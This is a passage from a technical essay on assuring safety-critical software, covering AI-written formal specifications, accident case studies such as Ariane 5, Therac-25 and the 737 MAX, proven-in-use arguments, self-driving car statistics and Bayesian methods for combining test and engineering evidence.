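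People used to trust formally verified software such as seL4 and CompCert because of the researchers' reputations, peer review and years of use by others. Even those systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers cannot keep up. He advises people to stop using the phrase for whole programs and instead state which properties of which program have been proved, and list everything that readers must trust.

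AI-written specifications make the problem worse. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, collect several measurements in *The proof is in the spec*. When leading models wrote TLA+ descriptions of real systems, almost all were valid TLA+, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time. Asked to describe one program, Claude returned essentially the specification from a well-known research paper. In a separate study, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

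Some errors in formal statements are hard to spot. Researchers gave a translation tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool wrote it in Lean with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement has no cases to check and Lean accepts a proof of it. A safety rule can have the same flaw. Any program satisfies the rule "If the pressure is above 160 and below 150 bar, trip the reactor", including one that never trips the reactor.

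Proving the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did, solves part of this problem well, because readers no longer have to trust the compiler or a mathematical description of the programming language. Such a proof should catch bugs like those in CompCert's front end. It would also have to account for an overflow in the runtime, if the runtime is part of the compiled program. But a mistake like Verdi's wrong assumption about network reads could still be present in the proof's model of Linux. Keles thinks this approach solves only a small part of the problem, because somebody still has to choose the right property to prove. That seems too pessimistic for simple safety functions, where the property can be as short as the voting rule and the plant's engineers can read it. It seems right for a cockpit display, since nobody has a formula for whether a pilot will understand it.

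When a proof is about a model of the code instead of the code itself, Tolmach and Klaus recommend generating that model with a translator that follows fixed rules rather than with a language model. They suggest finding faulty rules by comparing the model with the program on random inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did for CPython. Fixing a rule then corrects that error in every later translation.

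## Evidence from software in service

Every hour in service also tests software on real inputs, so nobody has to guess the operational profile, and a fleet of aircraft or cars logs far more hours than a laboratory can. But this evidence comes only after the system's approval, and the failures can kill people. Investigators often trace the causes of fatal failures in great detail, which makes it possible to ask whether sampling, review or proof could have caught the fault.

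### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measures the rocket's movements tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

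Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. One value the software calculated depended on horizontal speed, which builds up five times faster on Ariane 5. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for 40 seconds because that had once helped Ariane 4 crews restart the countdown after a late hold.

More testing would have exposed the failure only if the tests had used Ariane 5's flight path. The failure was practically certain on that path, so one realistic simulated launch would have been enough. The Board found that such a test was feasible on the ground. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full-system simulations used a software model in place of the real unit.

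Engineers had examined every operation that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin ruled out an overflow in those three. The code did not record this reasoning, so outside reviewers had little reason to question it.

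A proof that no run-time error could occur, like the one for SHOLIS, could not have got past this conversion until somebody supplied a limit on the rocket's speed. The proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's limit, but it would have been worthless on Ariane 5 unless somebody compared that limit with the new flight path. Having the assumption in writing would at least have made it easier to check.

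### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from only 11 installed machines. Earlier models had independent hardware that blocked unsafe settings, but the Therac-25 relied more on software for this. After the accidents, investigators found related faults in the older Therac-20, whose hardware had prevented injuries.

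One person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL seems to have done minimal testing of the software separately from the rest of the machine. A manager told users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

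One of the faults was an overflow in a one-byte variable. The University of Washington's *The Yakima Software Bug* explains that the variable recorded whether the machine's settings were inconsistent, with zero meaning that treatment could go ahead. The software added one to the variable on every pass through a set-up routine instead of setting it to a fixed value. One byte can't hold more than 255, so every 256th pass returned the variable to zero, and the software skipped a safety check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on at full energy with the equipment in the wrong position.

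Almost any serious method could have found this fault. If testers had put the equipment in the wrong position and pressed the button at random moments, about 1,200 tests would have had a 99% chance of exposing it. A model checker would only have needed to follow the variable through 256 values, and a careful reader might have asked why the program incremented a yes-or-no variable. Another fault appeared only when the operator typed a particular sequence of keys within eight seconds. It is harder to find by reading the code, but a model checker that covered the timing of the machine's concurrent tasks could have found it.

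Service experience alone would have been a poor guide to the safety of the Therac-25. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, assume that the machines gave about 100,000 treatments, half of them before the first overdose. By the usual formula, 50,000 treatments without an overdose support a failure probability below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence. The next 50,000 included six overdoses, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per treatment, which is slightly above that bound. One reason may be that operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the keystroke fault, so the operational profile changed as they gained experience. In any case, one massive overdose in every 11,000 treatments would be unacceptable, and showing a much lower rate would have taken far more treatments than these machines ever gave.

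### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Bernardi and colleagues describe the role of MCAS, a program that lowered the nose when a sensor reading showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave falsely high readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manuals or adequately covered it in pilot training.

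The code seems to have met its requirements. A formal proof that it met them would therefore have succeeded, and random tests would have passed if their oracle came from the same requirements. Statistical tests could have exposed the problem only with false sensor readings in the profile, a simulated aircraft, realistic pilots and an oracle that checked whether the aircraft kept flying. Such tests are expensive because they need real pilots or convincing models of them.

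Reviewing the requirements would have been the easiest way to catch the flaw. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if that one failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation, so Boeing would also have had to test that assumption. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) argues that software engineers should stay open to the possibility that their discipline was at fault. This is reasonable, since writing requirements is part of software engineering, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing.

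These three accidents are a tiny sample, chosen because they are famous and well documented. Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of NASA spacecraft software is more systematic. She analysed 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Few were coding mistakes within a single module, which may be partly because earlier reviews and unit tests had already removed many of the simple ones. Even so, the pattern suggests that a project with good programmers should expect many of its remaining dangerous faults to be in the requirements, where a proof of the code would not reveal them.

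### The record of airliners

Civil aviation has the best record of any large user of safety-critical software. Daniels notes in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes a similar claim about software certified under DO-178, even though the 737 MAX crashes happened between the two papers.

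Both claims depend on what counts as a software failure. Daniels writes that in most computer-related incidents, the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. His example is a Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. The software delayed the braking systems because it had not yet detected that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. If failure means doing the wrong thing, as it does for statistical testing, then Warsaw and the 737 MAX both count as failures. The record is strong evidence that certified code rarely departs from its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are safe.

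The service record of aircraft software also includes the work of the pilots. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on automation less than it thinks, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

The record also doesn't show which parts of the standard practice deserve the credit. Daniels knows of no public data on the fault rates of software certified at the different DO-178 levels. He cites an analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, that found no significant difference between Level A, the strictest, and Level B. Level A's extra testing requirement is MC/DC, so the finding is another reason to doubt that MC/DC is worth its cost, although it comes from a single study that only counts faults. Daniels proposes an experiment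 in which teams check the same existing program to each level in turn and record what they find and how long it takes. He worries that companies looking for savings could otherwise drop something that matters.

### How much a fleet can show

A rare software fault can stay hidden through millions of flight hours. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice, injuring 110 of its 303 passengers and nine of its 12 crew, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. One of the aircraft's three air-data units had sent several false spikes in quick succession. The flight control software normally compared data from all three units, but its algorithm could not handle such a series. Investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. FlightGlobal reports that the air-data unit's failure mode had appeared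 only three times in 128 million hours.

If that aircraft had never flown, the record would have been 28 million hours without such a failure, which would support a rate below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 99% confidence. That bound is close to the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" failures but far above the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. The one event puts the observed rate at about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the algorithm may well have met the hazardous limit even with the fault, but Airbus still redesigned it.

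Model checking could plausibly have found this fault before it appeared in service. The required property is short: no series of wrong values from a single unit should push the nose down. To find a counterexample, a checker could search all patterns of spikes up to some length, including those no aircraft had yet encountered.

Fleet evidence builds up too slowly for the strictest targets. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they would have to fly for over 1,500 years without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour at 99% confidence. All 22,000 jets together would need about 70 years, and they don't run the same software. A new program starts with no hours at all, so regulators have to approve it on other evidence.

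Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that the standards cannot be evaluated by counting failures, because none are expected. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) goes further and offers little hope of determining at delivery whether software is fit for safe use. That is a fair description of flight control, but it is too pessimistic for a reactor trip, where a month of realistic tests before delivery can support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand.

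### Proven in use

Manufacturers often want to use an existing product in a new safety system and argue that its past operation shows it is reliable enough. Standards call this argument *proven in use*. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) explains that IEC 61508 requires a demonstration that dangerous built-in faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the product to reach its SIL.

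Some published criteria are lax. Schäbe and Braband quote a European railway standard that recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for SIL 3 and 4. A million hours without failure support a failure rate of at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 99% confidence, which is only SIL 1. SIL 4 for continuous operation requires 460 million failure-free hours at the same confidence.

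Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. SIL 3 for continuous operation requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, and showing this with 99% confidence takes 46 million hours without a failure. The client seems to have twice the necessary evidence, but the argument can fail for several reasons.

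The first is a different use. An operating system remembers what has happened since it started, so one "input" is everything it receives between start-up and shutdown, including the timing. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new use must have exactly the same distribution of inputs as the old one, and they cannot see how anyone could show this. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its clean record.

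It is an overstatement to say that the same few sequences must occur again. A random sample never contains every possible input, and statistical testing works anyway if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Bishop and Povyakalo's calculations showed that small, known differences weaken a claim gradually. Schäbe and Braband accordingly ask only for a typical and sufficiently similar environment. But Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 were both space launchers, and their engineers thought them similar enough. The client therefore needs to know which differences matter to the software, and must examine how the software works internally to find out.

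Some differences are hard to anticipate even then. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

The client also needs to have noticed every failure. If the logs recorded only one failure in ten, the bound from 100 million hours with no recorded failures would rise from 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that a Therac-25 overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. A log of only the overdoses AECL had confirmed would have shown none, although by then a patient in Georgia had sued the company and a Canadian clinic had reported an overdose to it.

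Software updates also reduce the operating hours available as evidence. Schäbe and Braband say that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component. For example, 10,000 machines take about 14 months to accumulate a hundred million hours. If the supplier updates the operating system every month, the current version has at most about 7 million hours, which supports a failure rate no lower than 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Relying on the operating record therefore conflicts with security, since an operating system without updates keeps its clean record but also keeps any weakness that attackers discover.

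Finally, the runs may not be independent, although the usual mathematics assumes they are. Part of the Linux kernel's memory keeps its contents across restarts, because the kernel uses them to generate random numbers, so a run can inherit data from the previous one. This objection seems the least serious in practice, because a few leftover random bits will rarely affect a safety function, but the client would have to show that.

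Proven-in-use arguments work better for protection systems that reset after each demand, because the inputs are short, the runs are separate, and plant staff usually know whether a trip happened. Ladkin and Littlewood extend this to some functions that store data between readings, such as one that trips when the temperature rises too fast. One part of the program calculates the rate of rise, so the part that decides whether to trip needs no memory. An operating system is close to the worst case for these arguments, because almost everything a computer does passes through it.

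### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car recognises pedestrians with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can write a complete formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers cannot prove that the network recognises pedestrians correctly. Reviewers also cannot read its millions of numerical settings as they would read code. Engineers can still specify simpler parts around it, such as a monitor that brakes when the planned path passes too close to an object, but the car as a whole needs evidence from driving.

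Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving this would take. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the number of clean miles needed is 3.0 divided by the rate:

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance. This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate at the human level to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

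Injury rates are much easier to measure than death rates because injuries are about 70 times more common. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers, who have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a low death rate by test driving before selling the cars to the public.

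Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first figure by carrying passengers, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
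|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |

The differences are far too large to be luck. Three crashes could easily have been eight or nine with worse luck, but that would still be about 85% below the human figure. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Other researchers can check them because they come from reports that Waymo must file with the US road safety regulator.

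This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people where they operate. The evidence on deaths is weaker because Waymo groups them with serious injuries. At the US average rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate at 95% confidence. The lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it cannot replace a count of deaths.

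The comparison has other limits. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. The benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive but not for the time of day. It also compares the cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, so the results don't show whether the cars are better than a sober, attentive driver. However, human drivers probably report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does, so the true difference would be larger.

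The miles also come from successive software versions. Waymo approves each release through its own safety process and describes the crash data as a check on that process after deployment. The data therefore support confidence in the company's methods more than in its latest release. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts proven-in-use arguments for learned components, but notes that the standards require exactly the same program and processor chip, and a history of, for example, a year or more. A network that engineers retrain every few weeks cannot meet these requirements.

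### Missing details in the record

Driving logs often leave out details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. A log might record that the monitor failed but not in which of these ways.

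Unnecessary braking is harder to identify than a failure to brake. If the monitor lets the car continue, the later recordings show whether that was safe. But when it brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

Salako and Muhammad imagine an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor's failure probability is no higher than about 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and who wants to be 95% confident in an upper bound on that probability after watching the monitor work. As in their 2025 paper, they calculate the lowest confidence in the bound that is consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. As long as the monitor has not failed, the missing detail about how to classify failures makes no difference, because there are none to classify.

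After one failure, distinguishing between the two kinds of failure can greatly increase the number of correct decisions needed to regain confidence. In one example, a monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who does not distinguish between the two kinds needs about 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence. One who does, and who has grounds to believe that neither kind is less likely than 10⁻¹⁵, needs about 10¹³, or 1,000 times as many. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second, would take four days to make 10¹⁰ decisions and more than ten years to make 10¹³.

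The gap arises because a good monitor might make almost all its rare mistakes in one way. For example, it might occasionally brake without cause but almost never miss a danger. A single missed danger is then very unlikely from a good monitor and much more likely from a bad one, so the assessor's confidence falls a long way. The assessor cannot see this from a log that records only "one failure", because a good monitor can be expected to fail occasionally in some way. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* misses a danger, the worst case is even more severe, and no amount of failure-free driving restores the confidence.

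These are worst cases, and the factor of 1,000 depends on illustrative numbers, such as 10⁻¹⁵, that Salako and Muhammad chose. The results also depend on the decisions being independent, which is doubtful when they are a tenth of a second apart, and on the log recording correctly whether each decision was right. Few assessors would hold beliefs as extreme as the ones that produce these results. But the error matters because an assessor who uses the cautious method on vague data would expect it to err on the safe side, and it may not. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest confidence. Recording the type of each failure would be better, and if a monitor fails once in a trillion decisions, its failures would be rare enough to investigate individually.

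## Combining test results with engineering evidence

Regulators almost never approve safety-critical software on one kind of evidence. The tests a project can practically run fall well short of demonstrating the strictest reliability targets, and reviews and proofs give no failure probability. An assessor may have a proof, inspection records and a log of 1,000 clean tests, and must decide how much confidence they justify together. A short calculation can combine them, but it needs a number for the strength of the engineering evidence, and nobody has a good way to find that number. Designers can also combine evidence through the system's design, for instance by backing up a complex program with a simple one.

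### Adding a belief to a test result

Suppose an assessor studies the reviews and proofs for the reactor trip software and gives it a probability c of having no fault. If it does have a fault, it fails on some fraction p of demands, and the assessor has no idea what p is. Engineers then run n random tests from the operational profile and see no failure. Fault-free software always passes, while faulty software passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the clean run makes the assessor more confident that there is no fault. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the software fails on the next demand is now

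(1 − c)p(1 − p)ⁿ / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ).

The assessor still doesn't know p, and so uses whichever value gives the highest answer. This is the simplest case of *conservative Bayesian inference*.

Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the software has no fault (c = 0.5), and the software then passes 1,000 tests (n = 1,000). Software with a failure probability of p = 0.01 per test would almost never pass them all, so that possibility adds almost nothing to the expected probability of failure. Software with p = 0.0001 would probably pass but would seldom fail afterwards, and the expected probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The worst case is p = 0.00128. Such software passes all 1,000 tests 28% of the time, so passing them raises the assessor's confidence that there is no fault from 50% to 78%. Multiplying the remaining 22% by 0.00128 gives an expected probability of failure of 2.8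 × 10⁻⁴.

The top row of the table is for an observer with no engineering evidence, who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*).

| Belief that there is no fault | Failure probability after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 10,000 |
| 10%, worst case | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11,000 |
| 50%, worst case | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,800 |
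| 90%, worst case | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 390 |
| 99%, worst case | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 |

Raising the belief from 90% to 99% helps about as much as running ten times as many tests. These figures average over the assessor's uncertainty, so they are not confidence bounds. On their own, 1,000 tests without a failure give a 99% confidence upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻³ on the probability of failure.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed the method to examine an argument from the licensing of Sizewell B. Roughly, the argument was that experts were fairly sure the software's failure probability was below 10⁻⁴, so it was safe to treat 10⁻³ as the true figure. Before any testing, this reasoning holds only if the experts are at least 99.91% sure. Experts who are only 99% sure must allow a 1% chance that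 the software always fails, which alone makes the failure probability 1%.

A few tests remove most of this problem. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst-case figure is 1.05 × 10⁻² before testing and 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ after 50 failure-free tests. It never drops below 5 × 10⁻⁴, however many tests are run, unless the expert also allows some chance that the software has no fault. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be comfortable allowing this for a simple, formally verified system. It is much harder to justify saying that a complex program certainly has faults but will fail extremely rarely.

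The uniform prior assumes more than it seems to. With that prior, 4,602 failure-free tests give a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands. In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, the assessor specifies only a few points of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest. The same claim then requires between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free tests, depending on the points, or roughly nine times as many.

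Confidence that software has no fault also supports claims about much longer operation than testing alone can. Fault-free software never fails, so an assessor who is 90% confident that the software has no fault (c = 0.9) can give it at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of future demands. The assessor still needs failure-free tests, because software with a fault might fail every week, and the tests make such frequent failures unlikely.

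If the software fails once during testing, the calculation no longer applies, because the software has a fault. The repaired program needs a new c, which should probably be lower than the old one because the reviews and proofs missed that fault.

### Where the belief could come from

The mathematics is not in dispute, but nobody knows how to justify a value of c. Salako and Muhammad list how best to derive such beliefs from varied evidence as an open question. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

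A developer's track record seems the natural place to look. Littlewood and Strigini considered the most favourable case, in which a company has used the same method on n similar products and every one was a success. An observer who starts with no opinion about the method, and so treats every success rate as equally likely, should give the next product a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of succeeding too. If success means having no fault, eight products justify c = 0.9, 98 justify 0.99 and 998 justify 0.999. Few companies have built 98 similar safety systems by one method, and none could know that all of them were free of faults, since a product may just not have failed yet. The Airbus algorithm behind the Qantas accident had gone more than 28 million flight hours without a known failure of that kind. The formula is also too generous to beginners, because a company with no products at all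 gets 50%.

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, distinguishes the proportion of fault-free programs among all those a method might produce from an assessor's confidence that a particular program is fault-free. A track record can blur this distinction. The thesis derives worst-case claims from failure-free tests, process records and proofs. Some of the results are very conservative, but he suggests that regulators can still use them as a warning about claims that rest on looser reasoning.

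Searches for bugs in proved software give a rough idea of what c can be. All the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in proved distributed systems were outside the proved protocols. An assessor could therefore defend a high c for the claim that the proved code matches its specification. But the calculation needs c for the whole program in its real environment, including the requirements, and the bugs found outside the proofs would make a high value hard to defend for any complicated program.

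A mistake that the specification and the oracle share, such as averaging the four sensors, also limits the result, because tests cannot reveal it. If there is a 5% chance of that mistake, and it would make the software fail on 2 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, the expected probability of failure per demand stays at 10⁻⁵ or more however many tests the engineers run.

The importance of c depends on the claim. After 1,000 clean tests, raising c from 10% to 50% improves the result by a factor of four, as would running 4,000 clean tests with c at 10%. An assessor who claims 3 × 10⁻⁴ from 1,000 tests and a 50% belief relies on both kinds of evidence. A claim of 10⁻⁴ from 37 tests and a 99% belief would rest almost entirely on opinion, and a regulator would be right to reject it.

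### Several versions of the same program

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts through redundancy. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use a voter to select the majority answer. This is called *N-version programming* or *software diversity*.

If the versions fail independently, combining them can make failures very rare. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million, a rate that 4.6 million failure-free runs can support with 99% confidence. Two or more then fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, so a program that runs once a second would fail about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, according to Butler and Finelli.

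John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on the same million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

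Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one demand in 1,000 is difficult, each team has an even chance of getting it wrong, and nobody gets the other demands wrong, then each version fails on about 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. If two versions failed independently, they would both fail on 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of demands. Instead, on average they both fail on a quarter of the difficult demands, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ of all demands, so a second version only halves the failure probability. A mistake in the common specification is worse, because every team will copy it.

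Daniels and Tudor quote a 1997 analysis by Les Hatton of data from the Knight and Leveson experiment. Hatton found that three versions with majority voting were on average five to nine times more reliable than a single version. They would have been nearly 500 times more reliable if the versions had failed independently. He concluded that several versions are preferable when failure would have very serious consequences, because nobody knew how to write one really good version. Daniels and Tudor think that better methods, particularly automated proof, have since weakened this argument. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, describe the benefits of diversity as still controversial and treat it as insurance against a development that goes badly.

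A project that has a second version of its software can also use it as an oracle for random tests, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. This may be as valuable as using the versions for voting.

### Why tests cannot show independence

Butler and Finelli explain why engineers can't confirm that a system meets a strict target by measuring how often their own versions fail together. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, the system should fail about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. But if the versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Finding the error takes roughly as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's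 can show that versions don't fail independently, but they can't establish independence at the failure rates that aviation requires.

Engineers can still claim some credit for separate tests without assuming independence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, consider systems whose parts are never available for testing together, as at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. They assume the worst case, that the parts fail on exactly the same demands. If a system fails only when both of its parts, A and B, fail, a shared fault would show up in tests of either one. The tests can therefore be added together, so 23,000 failure-free tests on A and 23,000 on B support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ for the pair at 99% confidence.

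Under majority voting, using three different versions instead of three identical copies makes the justified bound 50% higher in the worst case for the same number of tests, even though it probably makes the real system safer. Two faulty versions are enough to cause a wrong vote, so only the tests on two of the versions count. With identical copies, every test counts because each one exercises the same code.

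### A tested channel and a simple one

Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. They considered a system with two channels, which fails only if both channels fail. Channel A does the full job and is too complex for anyone to believe it is perfect, so engineers estimate its failure probability by testing. Channel B does only what is needed to reach a safe state, and is simple enough that it may have no faults.

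Let P_A be the probability that A fails on a demand and P_B the probability that B is imperfect. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most P_A × P_B. The multiplication is valid because, once A's failure probability is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Learning that B has failed on a particular demand would make A more likely to fail on it too, since B's failure suggests that the demand is difficult. The method avoids this problem by assuming that an imperfect B always fails when A does, which is very pessimistic.

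The assessor's estimates of P_A and P_B may still be linked, mainly because the engineers could have misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common cause defeats both, which gives

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which C is 10⁻⁵, a limit from British nuclear practice, and each of the others is 10⁻³, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take over 400,000 tests without a failure, compared with 4,600 for channel A.

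The saving depends on 99.9% confidence that B is perfect, which would take 998 earlier successes by the track-record formula. With a more defensible 90%, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the engineers would need 46,000 clean tests on A to bring it down to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even so, an extra factor of ten from a small second program is worthwhile. In the chapter's own example, more work on either channel would gain almost nothing because the common cause makes up about 90% of the total, so the effort would be better spent on the requirements.

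Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the idea to programs that must meet deadlines. They would measure how long the code in channel A takes and calculate a guaranteed maximum for the code in channel B. These methods share almost no assumptions, so they argue that the common-cause term can be omitted for timing, provided the deadlines are right. They conclude that it is reasonable to claim fewer than 10⁻⁷ timing failures an hour.

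Burns and Littlewood also give a good reason for caution about perfect channels. In 1994, researchers published a proof of a method for checking that messages on CAN, a network used in cars, always arrive on time. Manufacturers used it to check systems in at least 20 million cars before other researchers found a flaw in 2007. Burns and Littlewood say the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines in practice, because the systems had time to spare.

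### What regulators accept

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) deals with software mainly through tables that grade techniques, such as formal proof and black-box testing, by how strongly the standard recommends them for each SIL. It highly recommends statistical testing for the final validation of SIL 4 software. However, according to Bishop and colleagues, the standard gives no guidance on how much evidence justifies a given level of confidence that a system meets its SIL.

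Its statistical annex, in Part 7, lists how many clean tests each SIL needs, but suppliers do not have to follow it. The version Daniels and Tudor reproduce also seems to contain an error. For SIL 1 in continuous operation, it lists 460,000 clean hours for 99% confidence but three million for 95%, although higher confidence must take more evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* argues that the annex is almost unusable for most software because its conditions on versions, patterns of use and the oracle are so strict.

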